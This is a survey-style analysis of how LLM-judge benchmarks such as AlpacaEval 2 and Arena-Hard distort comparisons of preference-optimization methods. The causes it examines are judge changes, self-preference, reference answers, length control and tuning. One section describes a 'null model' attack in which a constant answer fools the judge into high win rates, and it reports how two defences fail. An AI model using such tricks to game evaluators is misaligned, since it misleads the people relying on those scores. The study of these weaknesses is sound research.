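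### Judges that nearly agree

Changing the judge can also make almost no difference. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to a language model that fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, showed the judge each pair in both orders, and split ties equally. They repeated the test with a second judge. OpenAI released the two judges nine months apart, according to the dates in their names.

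| Test set | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 62.28% | 62.21% | 0.61 |
| kto-mix-14k | 65.87% | 63.80% | 0.56 |

Cohen's kappa measures how often two judges agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If every verdict on UltraFeedback were a win or a loss, two judges who each gave the trained model a 62% win rate would agree by chance on about 53% of comparisons. A kappa of 0.61 would then mean that they agreed on about 82%. They would have disagreed on nearly one comparison in five, but their win rates would still match because each judge favored the trained model in half of those disagreements.

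Jindal and colleagues conclude that their results don't depend on the choice of judge. This is convincing for their main claim, that training improved the model, but the finding is narrower than it may look. The judges are small models from one company, and the test compares one model with an earlier version of itself. It doesn't rank nine methods, and the judges' disagreements might not cancel out for another pair of models.

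Two other studies point to effects between these extremes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges on Arena-Hard. About five of the 45 pairs of models changed order, which gives a Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.78. At that rate, about one in nine of a survey's "A beats B" claims would have reversed with the next release of the same judge.

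A newer judge isn't reliably better either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested successive versions of judges on sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 4-billion one raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one set. Successive releases of another model, MiniMax, differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. No judge came first on every set. Two equally accurate judges can still favour different methods, because they can make mistakes on different pairs.

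### OpenAI has shut down the standard judges

The simplest solution would be to evaluate new methods with the old judge, but that judge is no longer available. Meng and colleagues use "GPT-4 Turbo" to mean gpt-4-1106-preview.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave two dates for the model's shutdown: 26 March 2026, in its list of past shutdowns, and 23 October 2026, in its list of upcoming ones. The March date is almost certainly right. The page describes that shutdown in the past tense, and a developer who replied to *Deprecation notice*, a copy of OpenAI's later announcement on its forum, said the model had already gone in March. The October entry may refer to fine-tuned versions, since OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned GPT-4 models for removal that day. For gpt-4-0613, an older GPT-4 version, the only date is 23 October 2026. By November, OpenAI no longer listed either model among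 its upcoming shutdowns.

| Results | Judge | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| Qu and colleagues: Anthropic-HH dialogues | gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| Qu and colleagues: Arena-Hard re-run | GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |
| Jindal and colleagues: both test sets | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 |

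The MT-Bench grades from plain "GPT-4" can't be reproduced either, because OpenAI has shut down both the March and the June 2023 versions. According to the last two rows of the table, the replacement judges will soon be shut down too. Anyone who wants to investigate the SimPO checkpoints' results with GPT-4.1 has until mid-January.

The benchmarks store the reference outputs as text, so a new judge can still compare a new model's answers with the old GPT-4 Turbo answers, but the resulting win rate doesn't belong in the same column as the old judge's. Some groups may still be able to use the old judge by arranging dedicated access with OpenAI, which says this is possible in some cases. If a judge has downloadable weights, anyone can keep a copy and continue using it.

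The shutdown also creates a new way to misidentify the judge, because some services send requests for a retired model to its successor without an error message. According to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, the automation platform uses GPT-4.1 to process requests for gpt-4-1106-preview from that date, but its menu may still show the old name. A researcher who ran a benchmark through such a service could unknowingly report the old model as the judge.

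The official AlpacaEval 2 judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, was shut down in March 2026, so a later result probably came from another judge, whatever the paper calls it. Qu and colleagues' paper appeared in October 2026. They write that they followed the official settings but don't name the judge, so it would be worth asking which one they used. They may have run the tests before the shutdown. Their SimPO model has an LC win rate of 19.7%, against 22.0% in the SimPO paper, and without the judge's name a reader can't tell whether the training or the judge accounts for the difference.

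### Judges and their relatives

A judge may also favour its own answers, or those of models from the same family. If GPT-4 ranks GPT-4's answers first, they may be the best answers, so a naive comparison mixes bias with quality, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Researchers have to estimate the answers' quality in some other way and then check whether a related judge still scores them higher.

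*Play Favorites* (2025) used a statistical model to control for answer quality. It found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers higher, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. The effects were small, but many differences between models are also small. The score gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for example, was 0.02, about the size of the bias.

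Newer models show the same tendency. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge whether answers were acceptable. After adjusting for differences in judges' strictness and models' answer quality, it still found modest leniency towards a judge's own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a larger effect when eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. One of the two was usually the judge's own, so this figure combines self-preference and family preference. Without the scoring criteria in the prompt, seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

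In preference optimization, the effect of a judge's bias depends on which side of the comparison is related to the judge. GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and opponent in AlpacaEval 2, so if it favours its own answers, the win rates of all the Llama and Mistral models there are too low. The differences between methods should be less affected, because every method faces the same biased comparison. But if one paper keeps GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference and uses a judge from another company, its win rates may be higher for a reason unrelated to training.

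*RainbowPO* raises the opposite concern, because one of its two judges, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, is from the same family as the tested models. The finding that Llama judges don't favor their own family is somewhat reassuring, though it comes from different models and tasks.

Training data can create a similar relationship. According to the AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4 and Claude judges may favour models fine-tuned on their outputs. If one method was trained on GPT-4's answers and another on Llama's, this bias won't cancel out, even with the same judge and opponent. No study cited here measures how much it changes the win rates of preference-trained models, so there is no figure to subtract. A survey can at least record, next to the judge's name, which model wrote the training answers and which model chose between them.

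## Check the reference answers, the benchmark release and the length adjustment

A win rate depends on the reference answers as well as the judge, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have each changed their reference answers between releases. A survey has to record which reference answers the model's answers were compared with, which benchmark release they came from and whether the win rate includes the length adjustment.

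### AlpacaEval 1 and AlpacaEval 2

Win rates on the second version of AlpacaEval are far lower than on the first. The table gives both win rates, in percent, for three models from 2023.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3 | 23.6 | 71.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4 | 5.8 | 64.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5 | 2.6 | 23.9 |

The first column comes from the AlpacaEval documentation. In the second, the figures for GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B come from Dubois and colleagues. The Vicuna-13B figure, for an open chat model, comes from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), which took it from the official leaderboard.

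Vicuna-13B wins 70.4% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, the reference model in AlpacaEval 1, but only about 6% against GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model in AlpacaEval 2. The SimPO model trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct wins 40.5% against GPT-4 Turbo. A survey that listed the 70.4% next to the 40.5% would put Vicuna 30 points ahead, when it is 35 points behind with both models on AlpacaEval 2.

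The gaps between models change too. Vicuna leads Alpaca by 44 points on version 1 and by 3 on version 2. Against a strong opponent, weak models score close to 0%, and even large differences in quality between them amount to only a few points. The same happens near 100% when strong models face a weak opponent. Subtracting a fixed number of points therefore can't convert one version's results into the other's.

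The judge and its output format changed along with the reference model. The two leaderboards alone can't separate these effects, but other results give a rough idea of their sizes.

The judge's output format probably matters least. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for two leading AlpacaEval 2 entries, win rates based on verdicts are only 2 to 3 points higher than those based on probabilities. The choice of judge matters more. When Dubois and colleagues tried three judges, all with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference, one model's win rate varied by 17 points.

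Changing only the reference can have a larger effect. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge throughout and found that its own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude 3 Opus. Those two opponents are much closer in strength than text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 Turbo. The gap is wider in a Chinese press report, 新智元's *首次击败GPT-4?* (2023), where the open model Xwin-LM-70B won 95.6% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 and 60.6% with GPT-4 on the same 805 prompts. The report predates GPT-4 Turbo, so the later change of judge can't explain that 35-point difference.

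Most of Vicuna's 65-point drop is therefore probably due to the stronger opponent. It's less clear how much of Alpaca-7B's 24-point drop is due to the opponent, because changing the judge can have an effect nearly as large.

### Arena-Hard v0.1 and v2.0

Arena-Hard's second release changed the prompts, the opponent and the judge. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the official settings of both releases.

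| | v0.1 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts |
| Reference outputs | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini for the hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
| Default judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 in the software, Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard |
| Adjustment for style | Not in the original protocol | For length and formatting |

The name "Arena-Hard-Auto" can refer to either v0.1 or v2.0. The number of prompts doesn't always show which release a paper used, because v0.1 has 500 prompts and so does the hard-prompt subset of v2.0. The reference model is a better clue. The o3-mini version used as the reference for v2.0 is dated 31 January 2025, so any earlier result must come from v0.1. For v2.0, the survey also has to find out which of the two default judges a paper used, since both are official.

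Lushtaku and colleagues tested eight small open models on both releases and on AlpacaEval's prompts. They always used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, as the judge, with the same prompt and scoring rule. These are the win rates for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78 | 81 | 50 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 54 | 53 | 15 |
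| Olmo-3-7B | 44 | 51 | 13 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 9 | 7 | 1 |

Because the judge stayed the same, the drop from v0.1 to v2.0 comes from the new prompts and the new opponents together. The models keep their order, but the gaps between them change. Olmo-3-7B-Think leads SmolLM3-3B by 29 points on v0.1 and by 11 on v2.0, while Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Olmo-3-7B-Think grows from 28 points to 35. A survey that compared one method's gain on v0.1 with another's on v2.0 could be wrong about which gain is larger, even if both papers had used the same judge.

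The AlpacaEval column also shows that the reference outputs, GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers from 2023, are no longer hard to beat. A model with nine billion parameters now beats them 78% of the time with this judge, which leaves stronger models little room to score higher.

Lushtaku and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable with the official leaderboards, since they replaced the original judges and prompts. Their MT-Bench column reports win rates against GPT-4's stored answers instead of the usual average grades.

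### A different opponent can change the ranking

Rankings from different references would agree if changing the reference raised or lowered every model's win rate without changing the models' order. This requires the judge's preferences to be transitive, so a judge that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. It also requires the sizes of the preferences to be consistent across pairs of models.

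Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 models, the AlpacaEval prompts and the AlpacaEval 2 judge. They compared every pair of models, showing the judge each pair of answers twice in each order. They then used each model in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings matched in 61% of positions.

These numbers sound worse than they are, because a single swap between neighbours puts two models out of position. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates, where the judge would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but the sizes of the win rates were inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If each model had one fixed strength, GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Four points is a small error when comparing a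 strong model with a weak one, but it is about as large as SimPO's smallest lead over DPO in the SimPO paper.

Models of similar quality are the most affected. On individual prompts, the judge's preferences were inconsistent 4.0% of the time for three models far apart in quality and 8.5% of the time for three close together. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, they were inconsistent 21% to 23% of the time, regardless of the gaps in quality. Papers on preference optimization mostly compare models trained from the same starting point, which tend to be similar in quality.

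Part of the problem comes from judges favouring an answer because of its position. When Xu and colleagues used one judgment per pair in random order, which is closer to how AlpacaEval normally works, a cycle did appear. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. They propose comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With length control, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, a modest gain for many more comparisons. They also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model with opponents near its level.

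In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) later studied which opponent to choose if there has to be just one. They used each of 22 models in turn as the opponent on Arena-Hard v2.0, with five judges, and compared each resulting ranking with the one obtained from all pairs.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a model in the middle of the group. The ranking based on it had a Kendall correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, so about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model, with a correlation of 0.82 and about 21 misordered pairs. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was almost as bad an opponent.

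Strong opponents work poorly because they win too often. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts don't show which of the other models is better. A weak opponent causes the same problem by losing too often. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found this pattern on AlpacaEval and with the other judges. They also found that the best and worst judges differed by 0.18 in their correlation with human rankings, while the best and worst opponents for a given judge differed by 0.18 to 0.31.

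Arena-Hard v2.0's reference for hard prompts, o3-mini, was among the better opponents in this study, with a correlation of 0.95. But the study's 22 models were mostly large and recent. The models trained in preference-optimization papers are usually small, and o3-mini is a very strong opponent for them. Five of the eight models that Lushtaku and colleagues tested had win rates of 4% or less against the v2.0 references.

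Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend that a paper about a new training method compare the new model directly with the existing method it is meant to improve on. If there are only two or three models, they recommend judging every pair. Either approach would give a survey more information about a method's advantage than two separate win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

### How the length adjustment works

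To calculate the length-controlled (LC) win rate, Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

As before, m is the tested model, b is the reference and x is a prompt. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns the sum in brackets into a probability, with a sum of zero giving 50%.

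The model effect, θ_m − θ_b, measures how much better the tested model is than the reference in general. It has the same value for every prompt.

**Length effect.** Δ is the length of the tested answer minus the length of the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function flattens for large values, so lengthening an answer that is already much longer than the reference has little further effect. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice between these two models.

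The prompt difficulty term has two parts: γ_x measures how hard a prompt is for the reference model, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty matters for this pair of models. The term accounts for a model doing better on some prompts than others for reasons unrelated to length.

The second step sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining predictions:

LC win rate = 100 · E_x[ logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

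Suppose the tested model is slightly weaker than the reference, with a model term of −0.5, and the judge favours long answers, with φ = 1. The standard deviation of the length differences across the benchmark is 800 characters. On three prompts, the tested model's answers are 800, 1,200 and 400 characters longer than the reference answers.

| Prompt | Model term | Length term | Difficulty term | Predicted win rate | With length term at zero |
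|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | tanh(1.0) = 0.76 | 0.5 | 68% | 50% |
| 2 | −0.5 | tanh(1.5) = 0.91 | 0 | 60% | 38% |
| 3 | −0.5 | tanh(0.5) = 0.46 | −0.5 | 37% | 27% |
| Average | | | | 55% | 38% |

The model appears to beat the reference before the adjustment and lose to it afterwards. For a model with short answers, the adjustment raises the win rate. GPT-4's answers average 1,365 characters, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4's win rate rises from 23.6% (raw) to 38.1% (LC).

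Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other terms separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the existing LC win rates. The formula also keeps the raw win rate's symmetry, so 50% still means that a model is on par with the reference.

Someone could manipulate a simple regression of this kind by cutting every bad answer down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers and got a raw win rate of 3.7% but an LC win rate of 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on φ, which reduced the LC win rate to 12.2%, still well above the raw rate.

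### The adjusted rate still depends on the judge and the reference

The adjustment changes only the length term. The regression still fits one judge's preferences, and θ_b, γ_x and Δ all depend on the reference model. An LC win rate estimates how often this judge would prefer the tested model to the reference model if their answers were equally long.

Dubois and colleagues show how much win rates depend on the judge. In this table, each row is a judge and each column is a tested model. The figures are length-controlled (LC) win rates in percent, always against GPT-4 Turbo.

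| Judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4-0613 | Mistral Large | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.3 | 30.2 | 32.7 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.7 | 20.5 | 28.2 | 43.3 |
| Mistral Large | 28.9 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 47.5 |

The order is the same with all three judges, which is reassuring, but the models being compared are fairly far apart in performance. Percentages from different judges aren't interchangeable, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scores higher with Mistral Large as the judge than GPT-4-0613 does with Claude 3 Opus.

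The adjustment doesn't remove every effect of length either. GPT-4 Turbo's LC win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was prompted to be concise or detailed, a much narrower range than for its raw win rate. GPT-4-0613's LC win rate still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information.

### LC and raw win rates need separate columns

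A model's LC and raw win rates can differ by more than the methods in a survey differ from each other, and either rate can be the higher one. In March 2024, the AlpacaEval leaderboard included a Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answer to each prompt was the best of 16. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 1,140 for GPT-4-0613.

| Model | Raw | LC |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-trained Mistral, best of 16 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
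| GPT-4-0613 | 15.8 | 30.2 |

The Mistral model leads by 19 points in one column, and the two models are level in the other. Both columns are correct because they measure different things.

Mixing LC and raw win rates can produce a ranking that neither measure supports. When Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several methods, DPO beat SimPO on both measures, with an LC win rate of 17.2% against 16.8% and a raw win rate of 13.1% against 10.9%. A survey that copied SimPO's LC figure and DPO's raw figure would put SimPO 3.7 points ahead. In the same experiments, the order of DPO and CPO does depend on the measure, as DPO leads by 0.7 points on LC win rate and trails by 1.4 on raw win rate.

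A paper's labels often don't show whether a figure is the raw or the length-controlled (LC) win rate. The appendix to *RainbowPO* treats "AlpacaEval2" and "Length Controlled AlpacaEval" as names for the same metric, although version 2 also has a raw win rate. The version of AlpacaEval in EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, uses the GPT-4 Turbo judge and reference but reports only the raw win rate and doesn't support length control. If a paper gives one figure and neither the text nor the code identifies it, a survey should mark it as "LC or raw unknown" and leave it out of both columns.

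### What the 0.98 correlation was measured on

The best-known argument for the LC win rate is its Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's human rankings. Dubois and colleagues calculated it from the 38 models that were on both leaderboards in early 2024. The raw win rate had a correlation of 0.94 on the same models, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

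The 38 models came from many developers and varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Li and colleagues got a correlation of 0.92 for 20 of the top models in April 2024. Lushtaku and colleagues tested other judges on 20 strong recent models and mostly got correlations between 0.67 and 0.78, with wide margins of error. They attribute the lower correlations to the models being closer in quality.

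A high rank correlation also says little about neighbouring models. Suppose a benchmark ranked 38 models and got every pair of neighbours the wrong way round: first and second, third and fourth, and so on. Each model would be one place off, so the squared differences would add up to 38. The correlation would be

ρ = 1 − 6 · 38 / (38 · (38² − 1)) ≈ 0.996

which is higher than 0.98. A benchmark can therefore match the human ranking almost perfectly overall and still fail to tell which of two similar models people prefer.

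Work on preference optimization needs to compare DPO and its variants, which often start from the same model and finish a few points apart. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena is good evidence that AlpacaEval 2, with its standard judge and reference, could sort the chat models of early 2024 into roughly the right order. It doesn't show that a three-point lead of one version of Llama 3 over another reflects a real difference, and it doesn't apply to other judges or reference outputs. Dubois and colleagues note that they tested the method only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English prompts, with one judge prompt.

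### A constant answer with an LC win rate of 86.5%

A model can also get a high win rate without answering the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model", which ignores the prompt and returns the same text every time. The text contains no useful information, but its structure confuses the judge about which answers it is comparing. They developed the text without using the benchmarks' prompts.

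| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the length adjustment made the problem worse. The regression compensates for short answers, and the constant answer is short, so the adjustment raised its win rate by almost 10 points.

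The attack shows that a high win rate doesn't guarantee useful or even relevant answers. It took deliberate work. Constant answers that contained only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of the time, so irrelevant text doesn't automatically win when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. The result isn't evidence that any paper on preference optimization has cheated, but training that rewards whatever a judge prefers could exploit milder weaknesses without anyone intending it.

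Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested two defences. The first was to keep the judge's exact prompt secret and publish only reworded versions. An attack developed on the reworded prompts still reached an LC win rate of 92.1% on the original prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge. The second was a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The filter missed a version of the attack with a 76.8% LC win rate when it was set loosely enough to accept all of GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers.

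The leaderboard's maintainers don't seem to have solved the problem either. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, reports that the null model is still in the leaderboard data, where it ranks first, and that the official leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024. Anyone who imports the data automatically for a survey would need to remove that entry by hand. For results from papers, the most practical safeguard is to read some of the model's answers, which is possible only if they are public.

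## Check the starting model, the training data and the tuning

Two papers can use the same judge, reference answers and benchmark release and still report very different win rates for the same method, because they started from different models, trained on different data or tuned the method differently. A survey table with one row per method makes the effects of these differences look like effects of the method.

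### Most of the gap between Base and Instruct exists before training

Meng and colleagues applied DPO and SimPO to five starting models. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
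| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

DPO scores 22.1 points higher in the Llama 3 Instruct setting than in the Base setting, but the starting models were already 19.8 points apart. In each setting, SimPO's lead over DPO is only about a fifth of the gap between the settings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 26.0% with no further training, higher than any method reached in the Base setting.

Other methods follow the same pattern. DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO and SimPO were each tested in the four Mistral and Llama settings, which gives 24 LC win rates. Differences between settings account for 83% of the variance in those win rates, and differences between methods account for 14%. The remaining 3% comes from methods doing relatively better in some settings than in others. These shares would change with different starting models, but a survey that draws on many papers may well mix models that differ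 even more than these four.

Subtracting the starting model's win rate only partly corrects for differences between starting models. DPO gained 12.0 points in the Llama 3 Base setting and 14.3 in the Instruct setting, which suggests it worked better on the stronger model. In log-odds, the gains are 1.21 and 0.65, which suggests the opposite. It's safer for a survey to print the starting model's win rate next to each result than to print only the gain.

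"Before training" also means different things in the two settings. The Base models had only ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public collection of chats. Meng and colleagues note that the developers of the released chat models haven't fully disclosed how those models were trained. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook cited earlier, lists Llama 3 Instruct among the models that used DPO. If so, "DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct" is a second round of preference training, while "DPO on Llama-3-8B-Base" is a first round.

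Some differences between starting models matter less. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 1% to 100% of UltraChat, then applied eight preference methods to each version. With about 10% of the chats, the methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full dataset.

### The training pairs change with the setting

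In the Base setting, Meng and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which other models wrote the answers and GPT-4 graded them. In the Instruct setting, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had the starting model write five new answers to each. The PairRM reward model then picked the best and the worst.

DPO learns only from the answers in its data. If another model wrote them, much of the training may be on answers that the trained model would rarely produce. Lambert gives this as a leading explanation for why the best results from DPO-like methods may be worse than those from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training.

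Meng and colleagues attribute the higher Instruct results to both the stronger starting models and the better data. They don't report a run that would separate the two, such as training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the original UltraFeedback answers. "Base" and "Instruct" therefore each refer to a combination of starting model and training data, and merging them, as the survey audited earlier does, mixes two datasets as well as two models.

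The effect of the labels is easier to isolate. When Meng and colleagues switched from PairRM to ArmoRM labels in the Llama 3 Instruct setting, DPO's LC win rate rose by 7.9 points, almost twice SimPO's original lead over DPO. IPO gained 11.2 points and ORPO 9.6, but KTO gained only 1.0, so it went from leading ORPO by 4.6 points to trailing it by 4.0.

SimPO gained 9.0 points with the new labels, but Meng and colleagues also raised its two method-specific parameters, one from 2.5 to 10 and the other from 1.4 to 3. DPO's gain is therefore the better estimate of the labels' effect.

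The SimPO paper concludes that differences between algorithms shrink when the starting model is strong and the data are good, but its results support this only in part. With the new labels, DPO and SimPO tie on raw win rate at 47.5%. However, SimPO's lead over DPO in length-controlled (LC) win rate grew from 4.4 points to 5.5, helped by its shorter answers, and the LC gap between the best and worst of the six methods grew from 16.2 points to 19.6.

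A survey that matches results by starting checkpoint alone can miss differences in training data and the number of passes over it. For its largest model, *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* starts from the Llama 3 Base checkpoint that Meng and colleagues released. But it trains on UltraFeedback combined with 12,359 pairs from another dataset, which make up about a sixth of the total, and it makes up to five passes over the data instead of one.

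Some papers reuse an earlier paper's whole training setup. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) follows the SimPO paper's Base setting for both Llama 3 and Mistral, with the same chat data for fine-tuning and the same preference dataset. Results like these are the easiest to compare across papers, provided the rest of the protocol also matches.

### Tuning can matter more than the method

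Every method has settings that researchers choose before training. The loss functions show what some of them do. For DPO, the loss on one pair is

L = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ] )

and for SimPO it is

L = −ln σ( (β/|y_w|) · ln π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) · ln π(y_l) − γ )

Here y_w is the better answer, y_l is the worse one, |y| is an answer's length in tokens, and σ is the logistic function. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives it. In DPO, a small β lets the model move further from the starting model. SimPO averages over tokens, which makes the quantities inside the loss much smaller, so its β has to be much larger. Its γ is the margin by which the better answer should outscore the worse one. The learning rate, which appears in neither formula, controls how far each training step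 moves the model's weights.

β and the learning rate interact. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that β also multiplies the gradient, which determines each update. Lowering β therefore slows training as well as loosening the tie to the starting model. Common optimizers rescale their updates, which offsets part of the slowdown, but researchers who try several values of β at one learning rate may still be changing the speed of training too.

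The learning rate alone can decide which method looks better. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | LC win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Maths score, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 |

DPO scored 48.2% with the ArmoRM labels, which the SimPO runs apparently used too. SimPO beats that by 5.5 points at the highest learning rate but trails it by 3.6 at half that rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷. A team that picked the lower rate could have honestly reported that SimPO was worse than DPO, and the maths column shows that a team that cared about maths would have had a good reason to pick it. On Gemma 2, three learning rates gave LC win rates between 71.0% and 72.4%, so sensitivity to the learning rate depends on the model.

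In the documentation for their code, Meng and colleagues call the learning rate the most critical setting in preference optimization. They warn that a rate of 10⁻⁵ can make a model repeat itself or write incoherent sentences.

DPO is just as sensitive. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports Elo ratings for five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained with many combinations of learning rate and β. The difference between two models' Elo ratings gives the expected win rate between them. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were 295 points apart, so the best DPO model should beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. DPO improved on the starting model by only 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training.

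Settings that work well for one model or dataset often work poorly for another. Mahadik and colleagues scored nine combinations of learning rate and β on eleven benchmarks. The best combination for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the preference dataset with UltraFeedback, the combination that had been best for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models became the worst. They trained each combination only once, so chance may have affected some of these rankings, but the results are a strong reason not to test a rival method with its published default settings on a new model or dataset.

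### Who tuned what, and how hard

Researchers who propose a method have more reason to tune it well than to tune the methods they compare it with. Meng and colleagues suspect that earlier papers underestimated the importance of tuning and reported weak baselines. When they tuned every method, they found that many DPO variants had no advantage over standard DPO. Only SimPO and R-DPO beat standard DPO on LC win rate in any of their four main settings, and R-DPO did worse than standard DPO in one of them.

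The SimPO paper still tried more settings for SimPO than for DPO. It tested four learning rates for every method, with 12 combinations of SimPO's own parameters and three values of DPO's β, which makes up to 48 settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. Even if all the settings were equally good, the best of 48 results would tend to be higher than the best of 12 by luck. The paper reports a standard deviation of 1.4 points for these two methods in the Llama 3 Instruct setting. If errors were independent and normally distributed with that standard deviation, the advantage would average about 0.8 points. R-DPO also had 12 combinations of its own parameters, and SimPO beat it by 3.6 to 4.8 points, so the larger search can't explain most of SimPO's lead.

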